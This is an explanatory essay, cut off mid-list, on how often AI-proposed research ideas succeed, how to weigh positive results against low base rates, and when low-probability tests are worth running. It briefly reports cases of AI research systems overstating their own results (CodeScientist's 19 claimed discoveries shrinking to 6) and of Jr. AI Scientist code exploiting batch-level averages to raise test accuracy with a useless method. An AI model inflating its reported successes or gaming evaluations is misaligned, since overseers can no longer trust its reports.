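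*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on research campaigns, with separate thresholds for discovery and learning. The learning threshold depends partly on how well an agent ranks candidates withheld from it. In 180 trials, agents passed the discovery threshold 85 times (47%) and the learning threshold 80 times (44%), but passed both only 51 times (28%). Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 passed learning in 11 of its 18 trials and discovery in 5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed learning in 6 and discovery in 11. A laboratory choosing between these two models would first have to decide whether it cared more about discovery or learning.

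### Rates from automated research systems

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one published machine-learning paper and its code, proposes an improvement and revises it until it beats the paper's method. Getting one working idea per paper took about ten generated ideas, so about 10% of all ideas succeeded. The success rate among tested ideas was higher, because human reviewers discarded some ideas before testing.

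Miyai and colleagues contrast this with a much larger search, *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which spent about a month on three problems: working out which AI agent in a team caused a failure, making language models run faster, and detecting AI-written text. It generated about 5,000 ideas, scored each with a language model, and tested about 1,100 of the most promising. Only 21 beat the best existing method (0.4% of all ideas and 1.9% of those tested).

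The system wrote five papers about its successes. Three human reviewers gave them an average rating of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of the five scored above the ICLR average. If only those two count as successes, the rate drops to 2 in 1,100, or about 0.2%.

Many of the failures are only weak evidence against the ideas. Experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped early because of programming errors. If the sample is typical, around 650 of the 1,100 tests never properly tested their ideas, and about 4.6% of the remaining 450 succeeded. A better programmer might have found more working ideas in the same list.

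The group that ran the 43-idea experiment on human and AI proposals later found direct evidence of this. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose improvements to two AI training procedures and then write the code to test them. For one procedure, the code ran successfully for 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas when the same model wrote it, but for only 42% when GPT-5 wrote it.

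The average idea in these experiments made results worse. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the unmodified procedure reached 48.0% accuracy. Ideas that required new code, rather than just new settings, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on which model proposed them. But the best of these ideas reached 67.4%. The average can therefore be a poor guide to what a search will find, because a laboratory can discard the failures and keep the best idea.

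Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that would score well when tested. The average score rose but the best score did not, because the model had learned to repeat a few easy ideas. In the second task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end. A laboratory that chooses among AI systems by success rate alone may pick the one that proposes the least risky ideas.

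Other systems have found small improvements to methods that people had already tuned. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent run 700 experiments over two days on the training code for a small language model. Twenty of them (2.9%) sped up training. That count alone is weak evidence, because if each test had a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, 700 useless changes would produce about 35. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* provides stronger evidence. It reports that all 20 changes also worked in a model with twice as many layers, and that together they cut a training run from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The article cautions that this was not a controlled study.

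An AI system's count of its own successes can be far too high, by about threefold in one case. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that ran hundreds of experiments on machine-generated ideas about AI agents and virtual environments, and returned 19 discoveries. After outside reviewers assessed them and people checked the code and tried to replicate the results, only 6 still counted as at least minimally sound and new.

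### Rates from laboratory hypotheses

AI-proposed hypotheses in biology have higher reported success rates, but these come from far fewer tests. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, researchers asked GPT-4 for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells while sparing healthy ones. Three of the 12 pairs they tested had higher synergy scores than the positive controls, combinations included for comparison because they should work. Given these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, three of which had positive synergy scores.

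The difference between 25% and 75% does not show that feedback raised the success rate, because a positive score is an easier target than beating the controls. The samples are also small. With 3 successes in 12 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The drugs succeeded in cultured cells, so the rate does not estimate the chance that a pair would help a patient.

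AI agents' hypotheses did less well in psychology. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that carried out three studies with human participants and had to record their hypotheses before seeing any data. In a study of visual working memory, the data partly supported two of the five hypotheses and did not support the other three. The other two studies contradicted the agents' predictions to a similar extent. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents had not adjusted their analyses to fit their expectations, so a low success rate can be a reason to trust that the results are honest.

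We still cannot tell whether AI hypotheses in biology do better or worse than experts'. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* notes that few studies have compared the two. Peltz's liver experiment did, but it compared only two drugs with three. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle from AI hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

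### Ideas that people believed in

Low success rates are also normal for ideas that seem sensible to the people who propose them. The best records come from A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows visitors either the current version of a website or a changed one. Teams build these changes because they expect them to help, but according to Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved what they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference, and a third did harm.

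Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected lower success rates from elsewhere: 15% at the search engine Bing, about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. They warn that companies may count successes differently and that nobody knows the true rates. The Airbnb figure corresponds to 20 successes among 250 ideas, according to the testing-software company AB Tasty.

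| Ideas | What counted as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist, all ideas (Weng and colleagues) | Beat the best existing method | 21 of about 5,000 | 0.4% |
| DeepScientist, tested ideas (Weng and colleagues) | Beat the best existing method | 21 of about 1,100 | 1.9% |
| Karpathy's coding agent (Kahn) | Sped up training | 20 of 700 | 2.9% |
| Airbnb search, human ideas (AB Tasty) | Improved a key measure | 20 of 250 | 8% |
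| Jr. AI Scientist, all ideas (Miyai and colleagues) | Beat the original paper's method | 1 of about 10 | 10% |
| GPT-4 drug pairs, first round (*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*) | Beat the positive controls | 3 of 12 | 25% |

The table shows that an AI system can fail more than 90% of the time and still have a success rate in the same range as that of experienced engineers improving a mature product. It does not rank the systems, because the tasks and definitions differ.

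### Surprising findings replicate less often

None of these rates separates the ideas that experts found counterintuitive from the rest. The closest evidence comes from the Open Science Collaboration, which recorded how surprising each original psychology finding was. More surprising findings were less likely to replicate (r = −0.24). If the relationship was roughly linear, about 46% of the less surprising half would have replicated, compared with about 26% of the more surprising half. That difference is large enough to matter, but many surprising findings still replicated.

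Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. A surprising claim starts with lower odds, so the same evidence leaves it with lower odds. Surprising claims may also have had weaker evidence, if journals were more willing to publish them. The correlation cannot separate these explanations.

The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better than how surprising the finding was. Researchers measure this strength with a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Of the findings with *p*-values below 0.001, 63% replicated (20 of 32), compared with 18% (2 of 11) of those with *p*-values above 0.04. The original team's experience and expertise made almost no difference. A laboratory assessing a surprising result should therefore give more weight to the data than to the team's credentials.

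### "Most counterintuitive ideas fail, so reject this one"

Rates like these encourage a simple argument for turning down strange proposals:

1. Most counterintuitive ideas fail.
2. This proposal is a counterintuitive idea like those.
3. Therefore, it will probably fail.
4. A laboratory should reject proposals that will probably fail.
5. Therefore, the laboratory should reject this one.

Most counterintuitive ideas almost certainly fail, but so do most ideas that teams at Airbnb and Netflix believed in. To favour an ordinary proposal over a strange one, a laboratory needs to know how much less likely the strange one is to succeed. The psychology replications suggest that surprising findings hold up roughly half as often as unsurprising ones. If the same ratio applied to proposals, and a laboratory's ordinary ideas worked 10% of the time, its counterintuitive ideas would work about 5% of the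 time. This difference is a reason to rank counterintuitive ideas lower, but a larger potential benefit could easily outweigh it.

#### Choosing the reference class

Deciding which past ideas this proposal resembles is harder. Every proposal belongs to many reference classes, and their success rates can differ enormously. Krenn first reacted to MELVIN's ten-dimensional design as a claim that contradicted a physicist's simple counting rule, and most such claims are wrong. But the design was also the output of a program that had calculated the quantum state from well-established physics, and most such outputs are probably right. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the correct class the reference class problem, and there is no formula for solving it.

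A useful reference class groups proposals by features that the laboratory can observe before the test and that plausibly affect success. Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that about 10–20% of ideas tested at Bing succeeded, but features that a competitor had already tested and released succeeded more often. A competitor's decision to keep a feature was evidence that it worked. For the same reason, an AI proposal that has passed an independent simulation belongs in a different class from one that nobody has checked.

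Narrow classes fit the proposal better but contain few cases. A simple compromise is to treat the broad class as if it were a certain number of extra tests:

estimated rate = (*m* × broad rate + successes in the narrow class) / (*m* + tests in the narrow class),

where *m* is the number of tests the broad rate is worth. Suppose the broad rate is 2%, the laboratory gives it a weight of 50 tests, and 3 of the 30 proposals it has run from its current AI system have worked. The estimate is (1 + 3) / (50 + 30) = 5%, compared with 10% from the laboratory's own record alone. The weight is a judgement, and should be small if success rates vary a lot between systems and fields.

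A laboratory that uses DeepScientist's 1.9% success rate as its base rate should not then raise the odds because a similar AI reviewer liked the proposal. The 1.9% already reflects DeepScientist's selection of promising ideas, so raising the odds would count the review twice.

#### From human surprises to AI proposals

A success rate for surprising findings by human researchers may not apply to AI proposals at all. The psychology findings already had data behind them when the replications began, while a new proposal may have none, so 36% is far too high as a default for untested ideas. A scientist who proposes a strange experiment also usually expects to spend months on it, which is a reason to drop weak ideas early. A language model can produce thousands of ideas with little effort, so its unfiltered success rate should be lower.

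Other differences favour the AI proposals. When a human finding surprises experts, it often conflicts with other evidence. An AI proposal may surprise them only because it combines methods from fields they do not know, and their surprise is then weaker evidence against it. Current models also write much better code than the 2025 models DeepScientist relied on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so programming errors should now spoil fewer tests. The human rates and the older AI rates are a reasonable place to start, but they cannot replace a laboratory's own record with the system it uses.

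#### From a low chance to a rejection

A proposal that will probably fail may still be worth testing. Each of Airbnb's 250 search ideas had about an 8% chance of success, so a team that rejected every idea likely to fail would have tested none of them. According to AB Tasty, the 20 that worked raised bookings by 6%, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A test with a low chance of success can be justified if it is cheap enough relative to the possible benefit, so a decision to reject one should take into account its cost and benefit as well as the success rate.

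### Successes reported without their failures

People usually hear about the counterintuitive ideas that worked, which makes such ideas look more promising than they are. Dharna and colleagues recount that after the release of The AI Scientist, an automated system for machine-learning research, a human researcher independently pursued and published one of its more creative ideas. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, speculated that the human and the AI had drawn on the same knowledge and reached similar hypotheses. The story is evidence that the system can produce a publishable idea, but it doesn't show how many of its other ideas were worthless.

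Lists of discoveries also don't show how often a system succeeds. *Kosmos* (2025) presents seven discoveries by an AI system that analyses data and reads scientific literature for up to 12 hours at a time. Three reproduced findings from manuscripts the system had not accessed, and four were new. Seven successes could come from ten attempts or from ten thousand, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to test the system's next suggestion.

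Miyai and colleagues show how to report results for both selected papers and the full set. Their system wrote 18 papers, and one of the researchers selected three that seemed especially good. An automated reviewer gave the three an average score of 5.75 out of 10, and all 18 an average of 5.30. Because the group published both averages, readers can see that the selection made only a modest difference.

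Journals produce the same distortion across a whole field. In the psychology studies, 97% of the original papers reported a positive result, but when those positive results were repeated, 36% of the repeats were positive. Part of the drop comes from journals' preference for positive results, which the replication project avoided by reporting every outcome. Anyone relying on the journals alone would have thought that almost all psychological hypotheses were right.

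### Proposals that nobody ran

Even a complete record of a laboratory's experiments doesn't show how often its rejected proposals would have succeeded, because an idea is labeled "worked" or "failed" only if somebody tests it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the earlier example of expert review, 14.3% of approved proposals and 8.9% of rejected ones would have succeeded. A laboratory that ran only the approved proposals would never have learned the second figure, and might have assumed that the rejected ones were all bad.

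*Hakken* (2026) describes a system that predicts biomedical discoveries and gives each prediction a confidence score. It produced almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses, and experts chose three with confidence above 0.8 for laboratory testing. Even if all three worked, anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the full list could work. The three results would give some evidence about high-confidence predictions that experts favoured, but almost none about the others.

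DeepScientist's record shows how testing a random sample can narrow an estimate of the success rate. Of its 5,000 ideas, 1,100 were tested and 21 worked. From those figures alone, the success rate of all 5,000 could be anywhere from 0.4%, if every untested idea was bad, to 78%, if every untested idea was good. But Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems, and the success rate was effectively zero. With no successes in 300 tests, the true rate is probably below 1%.

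This small sample also supports the system's method of choosing ideas. If randomly chosen ideas had worked as often as the selected ones, about six of the 300 should have succeeded. But the sample is too small to show that the selection missed no working ideas. Even if 0.4% of all ideas worked, a random sample of 300 would contain no successes about 30% of the time, and 0.4% of the 3,900 untested ideas would be about 16 missed successes. A laboratory can learn about its own rejected proposals in the same way, by spending part of its budget on proposals chosen at random (a random arm).

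### What a positive result is worth

A low base rate also makes a positive result less likely to be true. Suppose that 2% of a laboratory's AI proposals work. Its test detects 80% of the ideas that work, a figure known as the test's power, and wrongly passes 5% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 work, and 16 of those pass. Another 49 pass from the 980 that do not work. Only 16 of the 65 positive results, or about 25%, are therefore true.

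In general, if *b* is the base rate and *α* is the share of useless ideas that pass,

P(works | positive) = (power × *b*) / (power × *b* + *α* × (1 − *b*)).

A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into 16 to 49. A second, independent positive result multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 49, or a probability of about 84%.

| Base rate | Chance the idea works after one positive | After two independent positives |
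|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 34% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 33% | 89% | 99% |

People often misread a 5% false positive rate as a 5% chance that a positive result is wrong. Kohavi and colleagues found this mistake in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of a commercial testing tool. In their calculations they use 2.5%, because they count only improvements, and half of the false positives in a standard test are apparent declines. Even so, 26% of apparent successes would be false at Airbnb's base rate of 8%.

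A positive result is less likely to be true when the test has low power. If power is 20% instead of 80%, the likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 4, and a positive result at a 2% base rate has only a 7.5% chance of being true. Small pilot experiments often have low power, so a laboratory that uses them to screen counterintuitive ideas should expect most of its early positive results to fail to replicate.

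Very large effects also deserve suspicion. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published A/B test in which a new page appeared to raise the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%. On the new page, 12 of 75 visitors took the action, compared with 3 of 82 on the old page (*p* = 0.009). They calculated that the test had only 3% power to detect a 10% improvement, and that even if 33% of tested ideas worked, the result had a 63% chance of being false.

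That calculation assumes that real improvements are around 10%. If improvements of 300% were common, 80 visitors per page would have been enough to detect one. Kohavi and colleagues reply, in effect, that they have never seen a gain anywhere near that size in the tens of thousands of tests they have been involved in. They cite Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. A laboratory with little experience of a new kind of experiment cannot apply the law as confidently, because it does not yet know what a normal result looks like.

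#### When a second test is not independent

The rise from 25% to 84% holds only if the second test does not share the first one's flaws. In one project, Miyai and colleagues asked their system to improve a method for telling images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The test program handled images in batches, each containing only one kind. The system's code adjusted its scores using averages over each batch, so the scores reflected which kind of image the batch contained. Accuracy rose, but the method would have been useless on a mixed set of images. Running the code again on new batches would have given another positive result with the same error, whereas a specialist reading the code could see the problem at once.

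Repeated attempts also raise the false positive rate. Jr. AI Scientist could revise an idea up to 50 times and stopped as soon as one version beat the original method. If each attempt on a useless idea had an independent 5% chance of appearing to succeed, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The real figure is probably lower because successive versions resemble each other, but the first success in a long series is still much weaker evidence than a success on a single planned attempt. The remedy is to test the final version once, without further changes, on data the system has never used.

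#### What a negative result is worth

A negative result from a test with 80% power lowers a 2% chance of success to about 0.4%. But if programming errors end about 59% of tests before they finish, as in DeepScientist, a working idea has at most a 33% chance of passing, and a failure lowers the chance only to about 1.4% when crashes are counted as failures. A laboratory should record crashes separately from tests that ran properly and found no benefit, and should not treat a crash as evidence against the idea.

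## When a test that will probably fail is worth running

Whether a 2% chance of success justifies a test depends on what the test costs and what a success would bring. Suppose a test costs *c*, an idea that works is worth *V*, and the chance that it works is *p*. The laboratory gains *V* − *c* with probability *p* and loses *c* otherwise, so its expected gain is

*p*(*V* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *pV* − *c*.

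This is positive whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*V*, the break-even probability. A test that costs 1 and could return 100 is worth running if its chance of success is above 1%. The formula leaves out the value of anything learned from a failure.

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes an idea that was delayed because nobody made this comparison. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a new way for Bing to display ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and it went untested for more than six months until an engineer noticed how little work it needed and ran a test. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. If the few days of programming cost $10,000, a success of that size would have justified the test at any probability above 0.01%. Nobody could have known the payoff in advance, but even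 a payoff of $100,000 would have put the break-even probability at 10%, about the low end of Bing's usual success rate.

People who judge by feel tend to set the threshold much higher. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have tuberculosis and no further test is available. They should treat if the probability of disease exceeds harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is the loss from treating a healthy patient and benefit is the gain from treating a sick one. With a harm of *c* and a benefit of *V* − *c*, this is *c*/*V* again. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), calculated thresholds were around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The doctors' estimates of the separate risks roughly matched the published figures, so the gap seems to arise when they combine those estimates.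 Part of the gap may be deliberate, because doctors seem to count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than one caused by untreated disease. In one of the studies, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the doctors' intuitive 52.5%.

### Which test to run first

A laboratory with several possible solutions to one problem must also decide which to try first and when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which the options are closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and holds an unknown reward, but the searcher knows how likely each possible reward is. The searcher opens one box at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found.

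Weitzman gives each box an index, *z*, that solves

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)],

where *X* is the unknown reward and E means the average over all possible outcomes. Imagine that the searcher already has a result worth *z*. Opening the box helps only if *X* is larger than *z*, and then it helps by *X* − *z*. The index is the value at which the average improvement exactly pays for opening the box. In effect, as Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index*, it replaces an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The search then has three steps:

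1. Calculate the index of every option.
2. Run the option with the highest index.
3. Stop if the best result so far exceeds every remaining index. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose proposal A has a 50% chance of a payoff of 3, proposal B has a 3% chance of a payoff of 100, and each costs 1 to test. A's index *z* is 1, because 0.5 × (3 − *z*) = 1. B's index is about 67, because 0.03 × (100 − *z*) = 1. The laboratory should test B first because its index is higher, even though B has a 97% chance of failing. If B works, the laboratory stops, because 100 is more than A's index of 1. If B fails, the laboratory tests A.

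This plan has an expected gain of 2.485, compared with 2.455 for testing A first. The difference is 0.03 because the laboratory saves the cost of testing A in the 3% of cases where B works. Never testing B would cut the expected gain to 0.5, so including B matters much more than testing it first.

B also has a higher expected gain than A (2 compared with 0.5), so ranking by expected gain would have chosen it too. The preference for risk shows up when expected gains are equal. A third proposal that costs 1 and has a 50% chance of a payoff of 6 has the same expected gain as B, but its index is only 4. When an option either succeeds or pays nothing, and its expected gain is positive, the index equals the expected gain divided by the chance of success. For the same expected gain, a less likely success therefore gives a higher index. The searcher keeps only the best result, so a mediocre result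 that goes unused is worth no more than a complete failure, while a very large success ends the search and saves the cost of the remaining tests.

Weitzman's example involves two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, has the higher average payoff and always saves something. Yet if we ignore development time, as Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) do in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, alpha's index is 70 and omega's is 140. Starting with omega gives an expected gain of 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

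The order reverses if the laboratory can afford only one project, because alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone is worth 28. Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't work when the searcher can open only some of the boxes. The rule also assumes that the laboratory will use only one result. If every success is useful, as with separate improvements to a website, every test above its break-even probability is worth running, and a laboratory short of money should favour those with the highest *pV*/*c*.

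The rule also requires the options to be independent. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule that scores each option separately is always best when a result on one option changes the odds of another. Proposals from a single AI system may well share an assumption, so a laboratory should recalculate the remaining indices after each result.

### A ranking that depends on a guess

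B goes first only because we assumed a 3% chance of success. If its true chance is 0.5%, the test loses 0.5 on average, and B's index is −0.5. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the laboratory should not run B.

B's index is 50 at a 2% chance of success, equals A's at about 1.01%, and reaches zero at 1%. B drops from first place to not worth running when its chance of success falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point. DeepScientist's two success rates, 1.9% of tested ideas and 0.4% of all ideas, fall on opposite sides of that 1% threshold. No expert can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 0.5% chance, and learning the difference from experience is expensive. Running 100 proposals like B would cost 100, as much as one success is worth, and would produce no successes 61% of the time if the true rate were 0.5% and 5% of the time if it were 3%.

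### A cheap test before the expensive one

A cheap first test can make the decision less sensitive to this guess. Suppose this screen costs 0.1 per proposal and passes 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If B's chance is 0.5%, 5 out of 1,000 proposals like it are good and 995 are bad. On average, the screen passes 4.5 good ones and 199 bad ones. Screening costs 100, full tests of the ideas that pass cost 203.5, and the successes bring in 450. The expected gain is 146.5, or about 0.15 per proposal, whereas testing all 1,000 without a screen would lose 500 on average.

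The screen has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so a pass raises B's chance of success from 0.5% to 2.2%, above the 1% break-even point. Most of the saving comes from screening out 796 bad proposals before the full test.

| B's chance of success | Gain from testing at once | Gain from screening first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −0.80 | −0.12 | Hold back |
| 0.5% | −0.50 | 0.15 | Screen |
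| 1% | 0 | 0.59 | Screen |
| 3% | 2.00 | 2.38 | Screen |
| 10% | 9.00 | 8.63 | Test at once |

Screening is the best choice for any probability between about 0.34% and 6.5%. Below that range, even a pass would not justify the expense. Above it, the screen discards too many good ideas to be worth using. Doctors use two limits of this kind to decide when a diagnostic test is worthwhile. The laboratory should screen B whether its chance is 0.5% or 3%, so it no longer needs to know which.

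These gains depend on how well the screen separates good ideas from bad ones. If it passed 40% of bad ideas instead of 20%, screening B at 0.5% would lose about 0.05 per proposal. Even if this weaker screen were ten times cheaper, it would gain only 0.04, about a quarter of what the better screen gains at full price. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) found the same pattern in a model of drug development. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between a screen's results and clinical outcomes by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. They suggest that worsening screens could help explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratory tools improved enormously. Their model shows that this is possible, but they did not measure whether screens got worse.

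*The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025) proves that finding the exact best plan for which proposals to screen, and in what order, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for long lists. But in the paper's simulations, simple thresholds like Weitzman's identified the best next step in more than 92% of situations on average. The best plans used cheap inspections more often when there were many options that looked alike, as in a long list of AI proposals.

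### The argument for testing what nobody believes in

The calculations support a general argument:

1. A test is worth running if the chance of success exceeds the test's cost divided by the payoff.
2. Some proposals that nobody believes in have a cheap first test and a very large possible payoff, so their break-even probability is very low.
3. For some of these, the best estimate of the chance of success is higher than that, even after taking the experts' disbelief into account.
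4. Therefore, some proposals that nobody believes in are worth testing.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Experts can be right that a proposal will fail and still have no grounds for putting its chance of success below 1%. But their ignorance isn't evidence that the chance is above 1% either. The estimate has to come from the base rate, adjusted for whatever the experts know.

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from Bing. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,505 of its experiments and found that rare, very large successes provided most of the value. They show that when gains are this unequal, a company does better by running many small tests than a few large ones, because even a small test can detect a huge effect. They estimate that Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer filtering ideas before testing. However, they assume that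 each test is free and that only the supply of users limits testing. This is reasonable for a search engine that already has a testing system, but not for a laboratory that pays for every assay.

#### Payoffs are guesses too

Someone who cannot estimate an experiment's chance of success may be no better at estimating its payoff, and the two errors multiply. If B's chance and payoff could each be three times too high or too low, its expected return could be anywhere from 0.33 to 27, against a cost of 1. Even with the screen, a 0.5% chance of success means B breaks even only if a success is worth at least 67, so overestimating the payoff by 50% would wipe out the gain.

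This is a good reason to distrust precise rankings, but not to reject every proposal, because rejecting one also relies on a guess about its payoff. A manager can more easily judge whether a success would be worth at least 67. Sometimes an experiment can answer that question. Before deciding how many engineers should work on making Bing faster, Microsoft deliberately slowed the site down for some users. Kohavi and Thomke report that each 100-millisecond difference changed revenue by 0.6%, or $18 million a year, so the company knew what a faster site would be worth before building it.

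#### A large enough payoff can justify anything

An experiment with a promised payoff of a billion times its cost breaks even if its chance of success is one in a billion, and nobody can show that the chance is lower than that. A person or a language model can easily add zeros to a promised payoff, so a laboratory that accepts stated payoffs will end up funding the most extravagant claims. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

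Decision rules that avoid probabilities don't solve it. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) studies a searcher who has no idea how likely success is and wants to limit the worst possible regret. Testing a worthless option wastes *c*, and skipping a good one forgoes *V* − *c*. To balance these losses, the searcher tests with probability (*V* − *c*)/*V*, which is 67% for A and 99% for B. If B's proposer wrote a payoff of 10,000 instead of 100, B's probability would rise to 99.99%. But when the list of options is long enough and they cost nearly the same, the same rule means the searcher almost never starts, because the only prize could be in any of them.

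Larger payoffs are rarer, so a larger claimed payoff should be given a lower probability. Bing's gains are about as unequal as any that researchers have measured in A/B testing. Even so, the distribution that Azevedo and colleagues fitted to them implies that, among very large gains, one ten times as large is between 10 and 100 times as rare. Without specific evidence for the larger payoff, multiplying a claimed payoff by ten should therefore divide its probability by at least ten, so the expected return does not rise.

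Someone other than the proposer should estimate the payoff, and can cap the estimate at the largest successes on record in the field. This cap will undervalue a truly unprecedented idea, but a laboratory can accept that loss more easily than it can fund every proposal described as unprecedented.

#### Tests cost more than their price

The calculations for B assumed that the full test never makes mistakes and that reading a proposal takes no time. If the full test instead wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, and following up each false success uses resources worth 5, the expected gain from screening B at 0.5% falls from 0.15 to about 0.10. If reading each proposal also takes 0.1 worth of a scientist's time, the gain disappears.

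Confirming a real success costs money as well. In 2013 Bing's engineers tested colour changes that users could barely see. The changes did unexpectedly well, and the company repeated the test on 32 million users before trusting the result.

All of these costs belong in *c*. Including them raises the break-even probability and may rule out most of a long list of AI proposals, but it does not change the argument. When attention is the largest part of *c*, a laboratory saves more by automatically removing hopeless proposals before anyone reads them than by using a cheaper assay.

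#### Some tests can do harm

The formula counts the cost of running a failed test as the only loss. But an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible, or gives an AI agent access to systems outside the laboratory, could injure people who never agreed to the risk and would get no share of the payoff.

Weitzman's model can account for accidents by including a probability that opening a box destroys all rewards and ends the search. If B has a 3% chance of success and a 1% chance of such an accident, its index falls from 67 to about 50, and B still goes first. The model counts only the searcher's losses. We could also subtract harm to other people, but a large enough promised payoff would outweigh it, and promised payoffs are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. Small risks also accumulate. A laboratory that ran 100 tests, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, would have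 a 63% chance of at least one.

The laboratory therefore needs a separate rule for possible harm, applied before anyone calculates an index. Reviewers with no stake in the payoff should decide whether a proposal could seriously harm outsiders or cause irreversible damage. If it could, the laboratory should refuse it, however large the possible payoff. The same review must cover the cheap screen, since a small experiment with a dangerous organism can cause as much damage as a large one.

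The rule bars experiments that risk serious harm to outsiders or irreversible damage. It allows trials in which volunteers accept a known and limited risk, because a ban on all risk would end most medical research. Reviewers will disagree about what counts as serious, and some useful experiments will be lost. An experiment can return to the ordinary ranking if the researchers can redesign it to remove the hazard.

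## Choosing experiments by how much they would teach

A failed test costs money, but it can change what researchers believe and which proposals they run next. Bayesian experimental design estimates how much each experiment would change those beliefs before anyone runs it, then selects the experiment with the highest estimate. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment's result would bring. The statistician Dennis Lindley first proposed it in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026).

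### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about a question. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

The unit is the bit. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. An experiment's result changes *p* and therefore the entropy. Nobody knows the result in advance, so Lindley's measure averages over the possible results:

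expected information gain = entropy before − average entropy after.

In the earlier example, an expert gives an invented instrument a 5% chance of working, and a simulator passes 80% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. The entropy before the simulation is 0.286 bits. The instrument has a 13.5% chance of passing, which would raise the probability that it works to 30% and the entropy to 0.877 bits. It has an 86.5% chance of failing, which would lower the probability to about 1% and the entropy to 0.091 bits. The average entropy afterwards is 0.197 bits, so the simulation is expected to gain 0.089 bits. A perfect test would remove all the uncertainty and gain 0.286 bits. If the simulation costs a tenth as much as the perfect test, it gains about three times as many bits per dollar.

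In this example, a pass makes the expert less certain than before. The expected gain from a test can never be negative, but a particular result can increase uncertainty, and here the pass is also the result most likely to change a decision. A laboratory that valued tests only for making people more certain would count the pass as a setback.

An equivalent formula starts from the result instead of the idea:

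expected information gain = entropy of the result − average entropy of the result if the truth were known.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain for someone who knew who the person was, so asking it gains 0.80 bits. When the question is whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the figures are 0.89 and 0.88, so the gain is 0.01. That answer is hard to predict mostly because even someone who knew the person's name could not guess it. A noisy assay has the same fault, because its results vary a lot but mostly for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

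### Estimating the gain

For a test with two possible results, the calculation takes a minute. It becomes much harder when an experiment returns a continuous measurement. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review the methods. The basic one has four steps:

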